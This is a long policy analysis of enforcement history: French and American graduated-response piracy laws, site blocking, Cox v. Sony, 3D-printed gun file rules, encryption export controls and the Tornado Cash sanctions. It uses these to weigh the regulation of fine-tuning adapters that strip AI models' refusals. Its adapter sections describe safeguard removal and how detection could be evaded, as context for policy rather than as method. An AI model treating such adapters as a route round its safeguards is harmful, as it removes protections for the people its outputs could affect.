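France passed a law in 2009 that created an agency, Hadopi, to warn far more account holders while punishing far fewer. The first two warnings came by email. A registered letter could follow the second, and finally a referral to prosecutors. A court could then impose a fine of up to €1,500, according to EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)*.

The offence was failing to secure one's internet connection, so the authorities did not have to work out who had used it. In 2012, a court imposed the first fine, €150, on a man who said his wife had downloaded the songs.

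Few cases went beyond warnings. Hadopi's *Réponse graduée* (2018) counts 1,338,334 first warnings, 131,316 second warnings and 2,959 findings of gross negligence. That is one finding for about every 450 first warnings, and a finding was only grounds for a possible referral, not a conviction. The agency took the falling numbers as a sign that most people changed their behavior after a warning. Some surely did, but others may have switched to a VPN or to streaming sites, where the agency could not detect them.

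*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries, using data from the four major record labels. It found that awareness of France's graduated response law raised French sales of songs by about 22.5% and of albums by about 25%. Sales of heavily pirated genres such as rap rose most, as expected if people were giving up piracy. The gap between France and the other countries lasted until the data ended in 2011.

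This is the strongest result in favour of the French system, but the increase began in spring 2009, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning. The study therefore measures the effect of intense public debate about a coming law better than the effect of the warnings. A survey of about 2,000 French internet users by Michael Arnold and colleagues found no sign that the law deterred people from piracy.

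The number of people in France using peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025, according to Piracy Monitor's *France*. Arcom (2025), the regulator that took over from Hadopi, says the warnings contributed to this drop and calls them a unique but costly educational tool. But over the same period, cheap legal streaming and illegal streaming sites spread, and more people used VPNs. Piracy Monitor's *France* also notes that Arcom's annual report for 2024 acknowledged that some infringement had become impossible to observe.

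France's highest administrative court has since weakened the last step. On 30 April 2026 it held that part of the system breaks European law, according to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*. Arcom must now get a judge's approval before it matches, for a third time, a person's identity to the works they shared, and providers must store the data separately. Arcom can still send the first two warnings, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. It is now uncertain whether France can punish people in ordinary cases.

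The American version, the Copyright Alert System, carried no legal penalty. Five large internet providers and the film and music industries set it up by private agreement, and it ran from February 2013 to January 2017. A customer could get up to six alerts. The later ones brought minor nuisances, such as a slower connection or a page the customer had to acknowledge. Providers did not have to disconnect anyone or give customers' names to rights holders. When it ended, the film industry's trade association complained that the system could not deal with determined repeat infringers. Its members appear never to have published evidence that it reduced piracy.

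### Closing sites, blocking sites and selling streams

Authorities have had some success against the services people use to share files. After the United States shut down the file-hosting site Megaupload in January 2012, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared film sales in 12 countries where the site's popularity had varied. They estimated that digital sales and rentals rose by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

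German police closed Kino.to, a popular illegal streaming site, in June 2011. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert examined individual users' browsing records and found that piracy fell markedly for only a few weeks. Users soon spread out among new sites that replaced Kino.to, which made the next closure harder. This study is compatible with the other, which measured legal sales rather than visits to illegal sites, but it gives a better idea of how quickly users adapt.

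Blocking seems to work much better when it covers many sites at once. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Danaher, Smith and Rahul Telang compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services, because its users went to other pirate sites or got around the block. After each of the two larger rounds, use of paid streaming services rose by roughly 10%, though the researchers followed users for only a few months. A patient user could still get around any of the blocks, but blocking many sites made piracy inconvenient enough that some people gave up.

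France has reported a similar result with live sport, where delay matters more. Piracy Monitor reports that audiences for illegal broadcasts fell 35% after the country introduced a faster blocking procedure in 2021. This before-and-after figure has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the British study.

Legal streaming also did much to reduce piracy. Spotify, which opened in Sweden and several other European countries in October 2008, let people hear almost any song instantly, either free or for a small monthly fee. Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that about every 47 additional streams on Spotify replaced one illegally downloaded track. Unlike the Swedish law, Spotify did not lose its effect after six months, because people found it better than piracy and kept using it. Nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of enforcement over the whole period. The two probably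 reinforced each other, since a person who is slightly worried about a lawsuit is more likely to stop pirating music if the legal alternative costs little.

### Suits that pay for themselves

The record labels gave up suing individuals, but one company still does it on a large scale. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films, filed 4,088 suits in American federal courts in 2025, up from 3,932 in 2024. TorrentFreak's *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025) reports that the company has filed more than 20,000 suits since 2017 and brings over half of all copyright suits in the country. It filed over 100 in one week of April 2026, according to Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits* (2026).

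Most of these cases settle confidentially within months for several thousand dollars, well above the $405 filing fee. Defendants who ignore the suit can owe much more. In 2025, courts ordered three of them to pay $97,500, $86,250 and $26,250. An innocent person may still settle, because a defence would cost more and being sued over pornography is embarrassing.

Strike 3's lawsuits show that a private company can identify and penalise thousands of individuals every year, and probably profit from it. There is little sign that the lawsuits reduce piracy, and the business depends on a steady supply of infringers. Strike 3 sues BitTorrent users because it can find them, but most online piracy has moved to illegal streaming sites, whose viewers don't reveal their IP addresses to one another.

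### Cox v. Sony

Rights holders also tried to make internet providers enforce copyright. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that they did so because infringement is so widespread that suing each individual "does little to stem the tide".

Over about two years, a monitoring company sent Cox 163,148 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. Cox's system of warnings and suspensions could lead to disconnection after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had permanently disconnected only 32 customers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury sided with Sony and awarded it $1 billion.

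On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Seven justices joined the main opinion, which says that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A rights holder can prove intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software for that purpose, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers whom the provider knows to be infringing is not enough to prove intent. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had applied a broader standard for over 50 years, based on knowledge and a material contribution.

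Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. A 1998 law protected providers from liability if they had a reasonable policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. She argued that providers now have no reason to keep such a policy, because they face almost no liability anyway. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut them off for years of piracy. The majority answered that the 1998 law only created defences and never made anyone liable. That is a fair reading of the text, but Sotomayor is surely right about providers' incentives.

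Under another form of liability, a company can still in principle be responsible if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. But the appeals court in *Cox* had already ruled that an ordinary monthly fee is not a direct profit from infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

The labels soon dropped claims of $2.6 billion against Verizon and $1.6 billion against Altice, now called Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). The Supreme Court also set aside a $46.7 million verdict against Grande Communications, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. Another provider, RCN, has asked a judge to dismiss what it calls the only such case still being contested, as Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges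 Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

The *Cox* ruling does not protect companies that advertise their tolerance of infringement. A Ukrainian hosting firm had promoted its service as "DMCA Ignored" because it disregarded American copyright complaints. Van der Sar recounts in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that after *Cox* the firm asked a Seattle judge to cancel a $42 million judgment, and that the judge refused. The money may still be hard to collect from Ukraine.

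*Cox* limits the liability that judges can infer from the Copyright Act. Congress can still place an express duty on providers. Members of both chambers have introduced bills to let courts order the blocking of foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Anyone who wants internet providers to act against harmful adapters would likewise be unwise to count on courts to create that duty.

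### Where adapters differ from songs

An adapter is as easy to copy as a song, and its copies last as long, so the Bhattacharjee result applies directly. Frightening most of the people who share a file does little to limit its supply if a few continue. One person in a country that doesn't cooperate could keep a refusal-free model available.

The biggest difference is that a BitTorrent user has to reveal an IP address to take part, while someone who trains an adapter at home reveals nothing to anyone. Publishing the adapter on a model hub makes it visible, but only the hub knows the uploader's address and who downloaded the file. Investigators would get addresses directly only if people shared the adapter through BitTorrent, as they did with Meta's leaked LLaMA weights in 2023. Strict enforcement on the hubs might push some adapters onto BitTorrent, where the sharers would be easier to trace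 but the files would be harder to remove.

Investigators would also find it harder to prove what an adapter does than to identify a copied song. A computer can match a song to its original almost perfectly, and sharing it without permission is usually illegal whoever does it. Deciding whether an adapter removes safeguards requires testing it, and different tests can give different results. A title such as "uncensored" would help, but uploaders would stop using such titles once they were treated as evidence.

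Copyright owners lose sales to piracy and will pay to pursue it. American law lets them claim damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proving any loss. Nobody has a similar claim against a person who removes a model's refusals, so a public authority would have to pay for the investigators and lawyers, and these cases would compete with other police work for money.

Legislators could create such a claim by letting anyone sue the maker of a harmful adapter for fixed damages. It would attract companies like Strike 3, which would have good reason to pursue defendants who are easy to find and likely to settle. Those would mostly be hobbyists who publish under their own names, including some who had damaged a model's safeguards by accident.

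More than 20 million Americans shared files, but far fewer people publish models with their refusals removed, so authorities could penalise a larger share of them. If there were 2,000 such people and authorities won cases against 100 of them each year, the chance of a penalty would be one in 20. A $3,000 penalty would then have an expected cost of $150, about 180 times the low estimate for file-sharers in 2004. That might well deter someone who uploads models for fun. It would not apply to the much larger number who only download them, and the authorities would first have to identify the 100 people, many of them abroad.

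Legal streaming has only a partial equivalent for AI models. Some people have a lawful reason to want a model that refuses less, such as analysing malicious code. If developers offered them a model that didn't refuse legitimate work, they would have less need for a stranger's altered version. But a person who wants sexual images of a classmate or help with a poison has no lawful product to switch to.

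## What did rules on 3D-printed guns achieve?

Rules on 3D-printed gun files have achieved little so far, while rules on the companies that sell gun parts have a better record. Governments mostly left record companies to pursue people who shared songs, but American officials have tried to control gun files directly since 2013 because a file that lets someone make a gun at home endangers the public. Like a fine-tuning adapter, a gun file is easy to copy, and people use it with equipment they may have bought for something else.

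### Defense Distributed

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department demanded that the group remove them, along with nine other files. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the department relied on the Arms Export Control Act and its regulations, which restrict "technical data" about weapons. Anyone abroad could download the plans, so the department treated posting them as a possible export. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the department told the group to treat the files as controlled until officials made a final determination.

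Wilson complied, but by the group's count people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. Many had used Mega, a file host in New Zealand, and copies were also on The Pirate Bay. "I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science (2013). The department had identified the publisher, contacted him and obtained his cooperation within three days, which is about as fast as enforcement gets but was still too slow to stop the plans from spreading.

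Defense Distributed sued in 2015 for the right to publish, and at first lost in court. In June 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the group post its files and to pay it almost $40,000. The group put the files online on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle three days later, and the next day Judge Robert Lasnik ordered the government to suspend the arrangement. In a later injunction, he noted that export law still allowed people to email or mail the files to one another within the United States. Wilson promptly began selling them to Americans.

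In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in lifting the restriction. In January 2020 the administration published rules transferring most control over exports of civilian guns, including these files, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules still required a licence to post on the open internet ready-to-print files for certain guns and gun parts. More than twenty states sued because they thought the new controls too weak, and a judge blocked the transfer of control over the files. In 2021 an appeals court lifted that order, holding that the law did not let courts review the decision.

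Six years of litigation produced an export control on a kind of file that had been on foreign servers since the first week after its release in 2013. The control may have kept some designs off prominent American websites. But new groups formed during the litigation, including Deterrence Dispensed in 2019. The organisation that grew out of it now offers more than 150 designs, according to the California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*

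### State rules on files

Some states have since restricted the files directly. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give them to unlicensed people. Long Island Business mentions a 2026 appeals court ruling on that law, which depended partly on whether such files are speech. California has let officials sue distributors since 2023. A 2025 California Department of Justice bulletin describes later laws, including a new offence of facilitating illegal gun-making and a ten-year ban on having guns for people convicted of additional firearm offences.

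New York created two offences covering gun-making files in its 2026 budget. Section 265.10 of the New York Penal Law makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making code to someone who lacks both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. Sharing is legal if the sender reasonably believes that the recipient will not use the code to break these rules, or if both people are outside the state. Possessing a file is an offence only with intent to make an illegal weapon or distribute the file unlawfully. These limits protect a researcher who sends a file to a colleague, but they are less help to someone who posts it publicly, because it is hard to form a reasonable belief about what strangers will do with it.

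The best-known enforcement action is California's suit against the Gatalog Foundation. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026) announced the suit on 6 February. The state and the city are suing two Florida companies and three men who allegedly run two websites. The state wants civil penalties and an order to stop distribution. Investigators downloaded files to a computer in San Francisco, which helps the state argue that a California court can hear the case.

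Finding the named defendants seems to have been fairly easy. The two companies are on Florida's public register, and the sites sell merchandise and ask for donations. One defendant publishes under the alias "IvanTheTroll", but the complaint gives his real name. People who want a following or an income tend to be traceable in these ways. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state hopes to identify later.

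No judgment in the case appears to have been reported. Even if the state wins, the files may stay available, because they are on Odysee, a video and file-sharing platform that is not a defendant, and other people have copies. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, persuaded Thingiverse, a large site for printable designs, to screen uploads for guns. That made gun files harder to come across by accident, but anyone who wanted one could still go to a specialist site.

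### Kits and parts

Ghost guns are privately made guns with no serial number, which makes them untraceable. Most of those that police found in the years when their numbers grew rapidly began as kits rather than 3D-printing files. Companies used to sell nearly finished parts that a buyer could complete at home. They ran no background checks, on the theory that an unfinished part was not yet a gun.

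In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule, effective that August, that treated many of these kits as guns. Sellers then had to obtain a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, record sales and put serial numbers on the products, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Manufacturers and gun owners argued that ATF had gone beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968, and lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court let the rule remain in effect while the case went on.

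The Court upheld the rule on 26 March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, found that the 1968 act covers at least some kits. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so they would lose if it was valid for any product. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* that sellers can still dispute how the rule applies to a particular product. A kit that takes special tools or expertise to finish may fall outside the rule.

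The rule put no duty on a hobbyist who made a gun at home for personal use. It affected hobbyists indirectly, by changing what companies could sell without a background check. Those companies had money and inventory they could lose in court. Polymer80, whose products were by far the most common among recovered kit guns, settled a suit by Los Angeles in 2023, with the company and its founders agreeing to pay $5 million. It went out of business in 2024. That year a federal judge ordered another seller, Indie Guns of Florida, to pay New York $7.8 million.

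Local governments are now targeting more ordinary supplies. In October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that Polymaker deliberately marketed filament for illegal guns (Sharp, 2026, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*). The marketing allegation is very important because nearly everyone who buys filament uses it for something harmless. Without it, the suit would be like suing a graphics card maker because someone used one of its cards to train an adapter.

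### Printers that refuse

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could require 3D printers to detect and block gun parts. Software would compare each design with a library of known parts and reject anything too similar. The laws resemble a duty on AI developers to make models refuse dangerous requests, and have some of the same problems.

New York's act, which the governor signed on 27 May according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026), leaves the technical questions to experts. New York Executive Law's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives officials 90 days to convene a working group, the group a year to recommend standards, and the state nine months to turn them into rules. The ban on selling printers without firearm prevention technology begins a year after that. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process will take about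 three years and the ban will start in 2029 at the earliest. If the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group finds that it is.

Once the ban starts, the attorney general can seek court orders against sellers. New York General Business Law's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also sets a $5,000 penalty for each unlawful sale by a member of the gun industry, and exempts buyers with both gunsmith's and federal licences. It regulates sales and deliveries, so people may keep printers they already own.

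California's law, AB 2047, is even more tentative. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), its guidance and sales ban both depend on a standard for blocking technology that ASTM International, a private standards body, has not yet written. The state's Department of Justice will start checking for one by July 2027. If a suitable standard appears, the department has 24 months to publish guidance, and the sales ban follows a year later. If the standard appeared in July 2027, the ban could start in July 2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

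An earlier version of AB 2047 would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software to make guns. The bill included that offence when the California Senate Public Safety Committee analysed it, but legislators later removed the offence, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. The final law places duties on manufacturers and sellers but not on a person who disables the software at home, although other California laws still forbid that person to make the gun.

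People in the industry disagree about whether blocking can work. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, calls the method mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says his association supports the laws but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print somewhere else. EFF, writing about New York's bill, adds that they could build their own printers from widely available equipment.

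Stricter software would catch more altered designs, but it would also block more innocent ones. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, points out that many gun parts look like pipes and hooks. She also gives the best argument for trying the software, which is that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easy option, and many would-be makers might give up if their printer blocked the design. This is plausible for a curious teenager with a new printer, but much less so for someone who makes guns to sell. More than three million printers without the technology are also already in use around the world.

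Neither law has blocked a single print yet, so there is no enforcement record to judge.

### Guns and the people who may not have them

A law against the finished gun is simpler to enforce, since the police only have to find the gun and check it for a serial number. About a third of American states now ban or regulate unserialised guns. New York has made manufacturing one a serious felony. In spring 2026 Virginia's governor signed a ban on making, selling and possessing them, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York budget agreement establishes first ban on 3D-printed ghost guns*.

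These laws do put individual makers in prison. In 2024 a New York court sentenced Dexter Taylor, a software engineer who built guns in his Brooklyn home, to ten years. Investigators had noticed him buying gun parts. Police also find workshops belonging to very young makers. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes a San Jose case in which police took two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns from an 18-year-old's bedroom, which put those guns out of use whatever happened to the files on his computer.

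Federal law also forbids certain people, such as those with felony convictions, to have any gun, whether it came from a shop, a kit or a printer. Federal courts convicted between 7,000 and 9,000 people a year under this law from 2021 to 2024, and typical sentences run to several years. No rule on gun files comes close to this enforcement record, though only a small share of these cases involve home-made guns.

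Eric McGinnis of Texas was under a court order that barred him from having a gun. A failed background check stopped him from buying a gun part at a shop, so he made the part on a 3D printer. Nobody detected the printing, and he was caught in 2017 because police officers heard him firing the rifle in some woods. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to eight years.

### How many untraceable guns the police recover

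ATF counts suspected ghost guns that police forces recover and report to it. California's complaint quotes ATF's figures for 2017 and 2023 and its total of 92,702 for all seven years. An earlier ATF report gives the figure for 2021. The figures below for the other years come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

| Year | Suspected ghost guns reported to ATF |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2018 to 2020 | about 17,100 in total |
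| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | about 27,200 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

The national count still rose in 2023, the first full year of the federal rule, but by only 1%, compared with about 40% in 2022. Court filings in the VanDerStok case reported that recoveries had levelled off or declined in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore.

ATF's count leaves out guns that the police never find, and it depends on each police force to recognise ghost guns and report them. Some of the count's early growth probably reflects better reporting. The count also does not separate printed guns from kit guns, so it cannot show whether the rules on files made any difference.

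California's figures are even harder to interpret because the count changed partway through. The state's police reported 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 items a year from 2021 to 2025. From 2024, the count also includes auto-sears, small devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun, which could easily hide a fall in ghost guns.

The federal rule probably contributed to the change after 2022. Growth stopped soon after it took effect, it applied to the products that most ghost guns came from, and the Justice Department reported a 36% drop in the manufacture of miscellaneous gun parts. But other things happened at the same time. California banned the sale of unserialised parts in the summer of 2022, and cities were suing Polymer80. Violent crime was also falling from its pandemic peak, with murders down by more than a tenth in 2023 and again in 2024. Police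 recover fewer guns of every kind when there is less gun crime.

Researchers could separate these causes better by comparing states that already had strict bans with states that had none, where the federal rule should have made more difference. No such study appears to exist. Kit guns also last for decades, so police will keep finding ones bought before the rule.

Some makers may have switched to printing, as California alleges in its complaint that they did after the VanDerStok ruling. Everytown collected figures from about twenty police departments, which recovered roughly 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Better and cheaper printers would have caused some of that rise anyway. Even if every extra printed gun replaced a kit gun, the increase would offset only a small part of the substantial fall in kit guns. But the number could grow, and police say a printed gun was probably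 used to kill Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in 2024.

### Prosecutions in Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan forbid almost everyone to make a gun at home by any method, so prosecutors there do not need a special rule about printing. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura, a university employee who had posted videos of his 3D-printed guns online, to two years in prison for making them. In 2019 a British court sentenced Tendai Muswere, a student in London, to three years. Police believed this was the country's first conviction for making a printed gun. Officers had found the parts while searching his flat for drugs.

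In both cases the law clearly covered the person and the penalty was real. One man was identified because he wanted an audience, and the other person because of a search for something else. Printed guns have remained uncommon in both countries, but guns in general are also uncommon there, and ammunition is hard to get. A strict ban also cannot stop everyone. The man who shot the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a homemade gun that was not printed.

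### What carries over to adapters

The history of gun files suggests that an order to take down a popular adapter would come too late to remove it from circulation. The 2013 plans spread within two days, and someone published a version of Gemma 4 without its safeguards within hours of the model's release. The history of gun files also suggests that authorities would find the best-known publishers first. A person who runs a website, sells merchandise or wants credit for an adapter is much easier to identify than one who posts a single file under a throwaway name.

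The kit rule is the more hopeful precedent, but it has no close equivalent for adapters. It worked because makers had to buy new parts for each gun. A fine-tuner downloads the original model once and can make any number of adapters from it. The duties Williams and colleagues prefer to place on original developers resemble the kit rule because they regulate the company that supplies the main component, but these companies have already released many models that they cannot take back.

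A blocking rule would also be harder to write for home computers than for printers. Software can compare the shape of a gun part with a library of known shapes. But it could hardly distinguish training an adapter to remove refusals from training one to imitate a blogger from the arithmetic alone, because both apply the same operations to different text. Software could inspect the text, but the computer's owner could switch it off, and California's legislators have already declined to punish people for disabling blocking software on a printer.

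The biggest difference between a gun file and an adapter is that the gun file is harmless until someone makes the gun. The gun costs money, takes hours to make, and has to be stored and usually carried to be used. Each of those steps gives the police a chance to find it, and most successful prosecutions of makers have depended on one of them. An adapter involves none of these steps because the shared file is already the finished product. People can keep it encrypted on a laptop and use it there, and if the police seize the laptop, every other copy still works.

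For the same reason, a law against possessing certain adapters would be weaker than a law against possessing ghost guns. Officers who search a flat for drugs will recognise a gun on the table, but they would have no reason to test the files on a computer. They would be more likely to test them if they suspected the owner of a crime that involved an AI model, such as fraud or making abusive images. By then they could usually charge the owner with that crime, and the adapter would mainly be evidence of how it was done.

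## What did controls on open-source encryption and cryptocurrency software achieve?

The United States has tried to control free software for cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages, and for cryptocurrency, digital money that depends on that mathematics. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption programs under the same law it later used against Defense Distributed's gun plans. It dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. In 2022 it imposed sanctions on a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, and American and Dutch prosecutors charged people who had built such programs. Some of them went to prison, but the software stayed available.

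### Encryption as a munition

Codebreaking had been very valuable in the Second World War, and afterwards the American government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but anyone exporting a strong product needed a State Department licence.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In the mid-1990s the government readily approved mass-market software with keys of 40 bits, which allows

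2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible keys. A computer testing a million keys a second would get through all of them in about 13 days. With a 128-bit key, a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

Companies followed the rule. Netscape, the leading browser maker, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days, using computers he had access to at research institutes. Lotus sold foreign customers a version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but gave the National Security Agency a way to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

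The encryption controls affected many people indirectly, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and a few companies chose that encryption. But an individual programmer with no foreign sales to lose had much less reason to cooperate than those companies did.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email strongly enough to defeat any known attack. A Senate bill had alarmed him by calling for government access to the plain text of communications. He gave PGP to friends, at least one of whom posted it on the internet, and it soon reached other countries.

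The Customs Service began a criminal investigation in early 1993. Zimmermann was easy to identify because he had put his name on the program, but proving an offence was harder. Prosecutors would have had to show that he was responsible for an export even though somebody else had uploaded the program, and that posting a file on an American computer counted as exporting it. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him and gave no reason.

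During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but did not stop anyone from shipping a printed book, so a foreign reader could buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild the program. In 1997, about 70 volunteers in Europe did this for a later version, spending more than 1,000 hours scanning pages and correcting errors. The exercise was partly for show, since unauthorised copies of PGP were already abroad, but it gave foreigners a version that nobody had exported illegally.

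The investigation put Zimmermann through three years of worry and a lot of legal work, and it also made PGP famous. It may have discouraged other programmers from publishing, but that would be hard to measure because nobody counts unpublished programs.

### Why the government retreated

The government loosened the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, and companies could export somewhat longer keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover them. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review. It also let programmers publish open-source encryption code online without a licence or a review, as long as they sent the government the web address or a copy.

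Since 2021, publishers of open-source encryption have had to notify the government only if their code uses "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Most open-source projects use standard methods, so they are exempt.

Litigation probably helps to explain why published source code got easier terms than retail products when the government relaxed its encryption controls, but it does less to explain why Netscape could suddenly sell browsers with strong encryption abroad. People who opposed the controls tend to credit the courts for the retreat. Judges had begun to treat source code as speech, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The White House announced the new policy four months later. But the ruling was not final, since the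 appeals court agreed later that month to rehear the case, and the ruling in the similar *Junger* case came only after the rules had changed.

The availability of encryption products abroad weakened the case for the controls. In 1999, Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. Officials had known for years that foreigners could get strong encryption, but they had kept the controls because they reasoned, correctly, that most foreigners would not bother to look for it.

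Commerce seems to have mattered most in the push to end the controls. By the late 1990s, people were starting to shop and bank online, and American companies were losing orders to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The companies' best argument was that preventing a customer from buying strong encryption in California did not help American intelligence if the customer could buy it in Finland.

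Companies complied so thoroughly with the export limits on encryption that their successors were still removing the weak versions 15 years after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the short keys from that period, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### How a mixer hides a payment

Cryptocurrency transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public record that lists the sending address, the receiving address and the amount. The addresses are not names, but anyone who connects one to a person can follow that person's money backwards and forwards. A mixer breaks the trail by pooling many people's money.

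Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, did this with smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. Each contract accepted deposits of one fixed size, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), so nobody could match a deposit to a withdrawal by its amount.

To move 10 ether privately, a user first has their software pick two random numbers and compute a fingerprint of them, a code that anyone can check against the numbers but nobody can use to recover them. The user sends the contract 10 ether and the fingerprint, which the contract adds to a public list. Some days later, the user asks the contract to pay 10 ether to a new address. The request includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list without revealing which one.

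That alone would let a user withdraw the same deposit repeatedly, so the request also includes a second fingerprint, made from only one of the two numbers. The contract records this fingerprint and rejects any later request that repeats it. An observer cannot connect the second fingerprint to the first without the secret numbers.

Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and a new address has no ether to pay it. Sending ether from an old address would restore the link between the two. Operators called relayers solve this by submitting the withdrawal request themselves and keeping a small share of the withdrawal.

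If 500 people have each deposited 10 ether in a mixer and the user has made no mistakes, an observer has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the user's deposit. With only five depositors, the chance would be 1 in 5, so a mixer with few users provides little privacy.

At first the developers could update the contracts, but in May 2020 they gave up that power by transferring it to an address that nobody controls. Thousands of computers around the world held copies of the contracts and ran them on request, so nobody could switch the contracts off without stopping Ethereum itself. The developers could still change or close the website that made the contracts convenient to use, but anyone with the right software could bypass it.

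### Sanctions on a program nobody controls

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury Department added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, making it illegal for Americans to deal with the service. The department said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. But $7 billion was close to the total that had ever passed through the service. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, identified about $1.5 billion of that total, roughly a fifth, as proceeds of crime.

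Companies reacted within hours. GitHub removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts, and the firms that connect most wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts. Some companies went further than the law required. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had already reposted it for teaching.

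Six users, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They lost at first, but a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law, which dates from 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court reasoned that owning something means being able to keep others from using it, and nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using the unchangeable contracts. It concluded that the contracts were not property, so the Treasury had no power to block them. The judges acknowledged that this left a gap in the law and said Congress would have to fill it.

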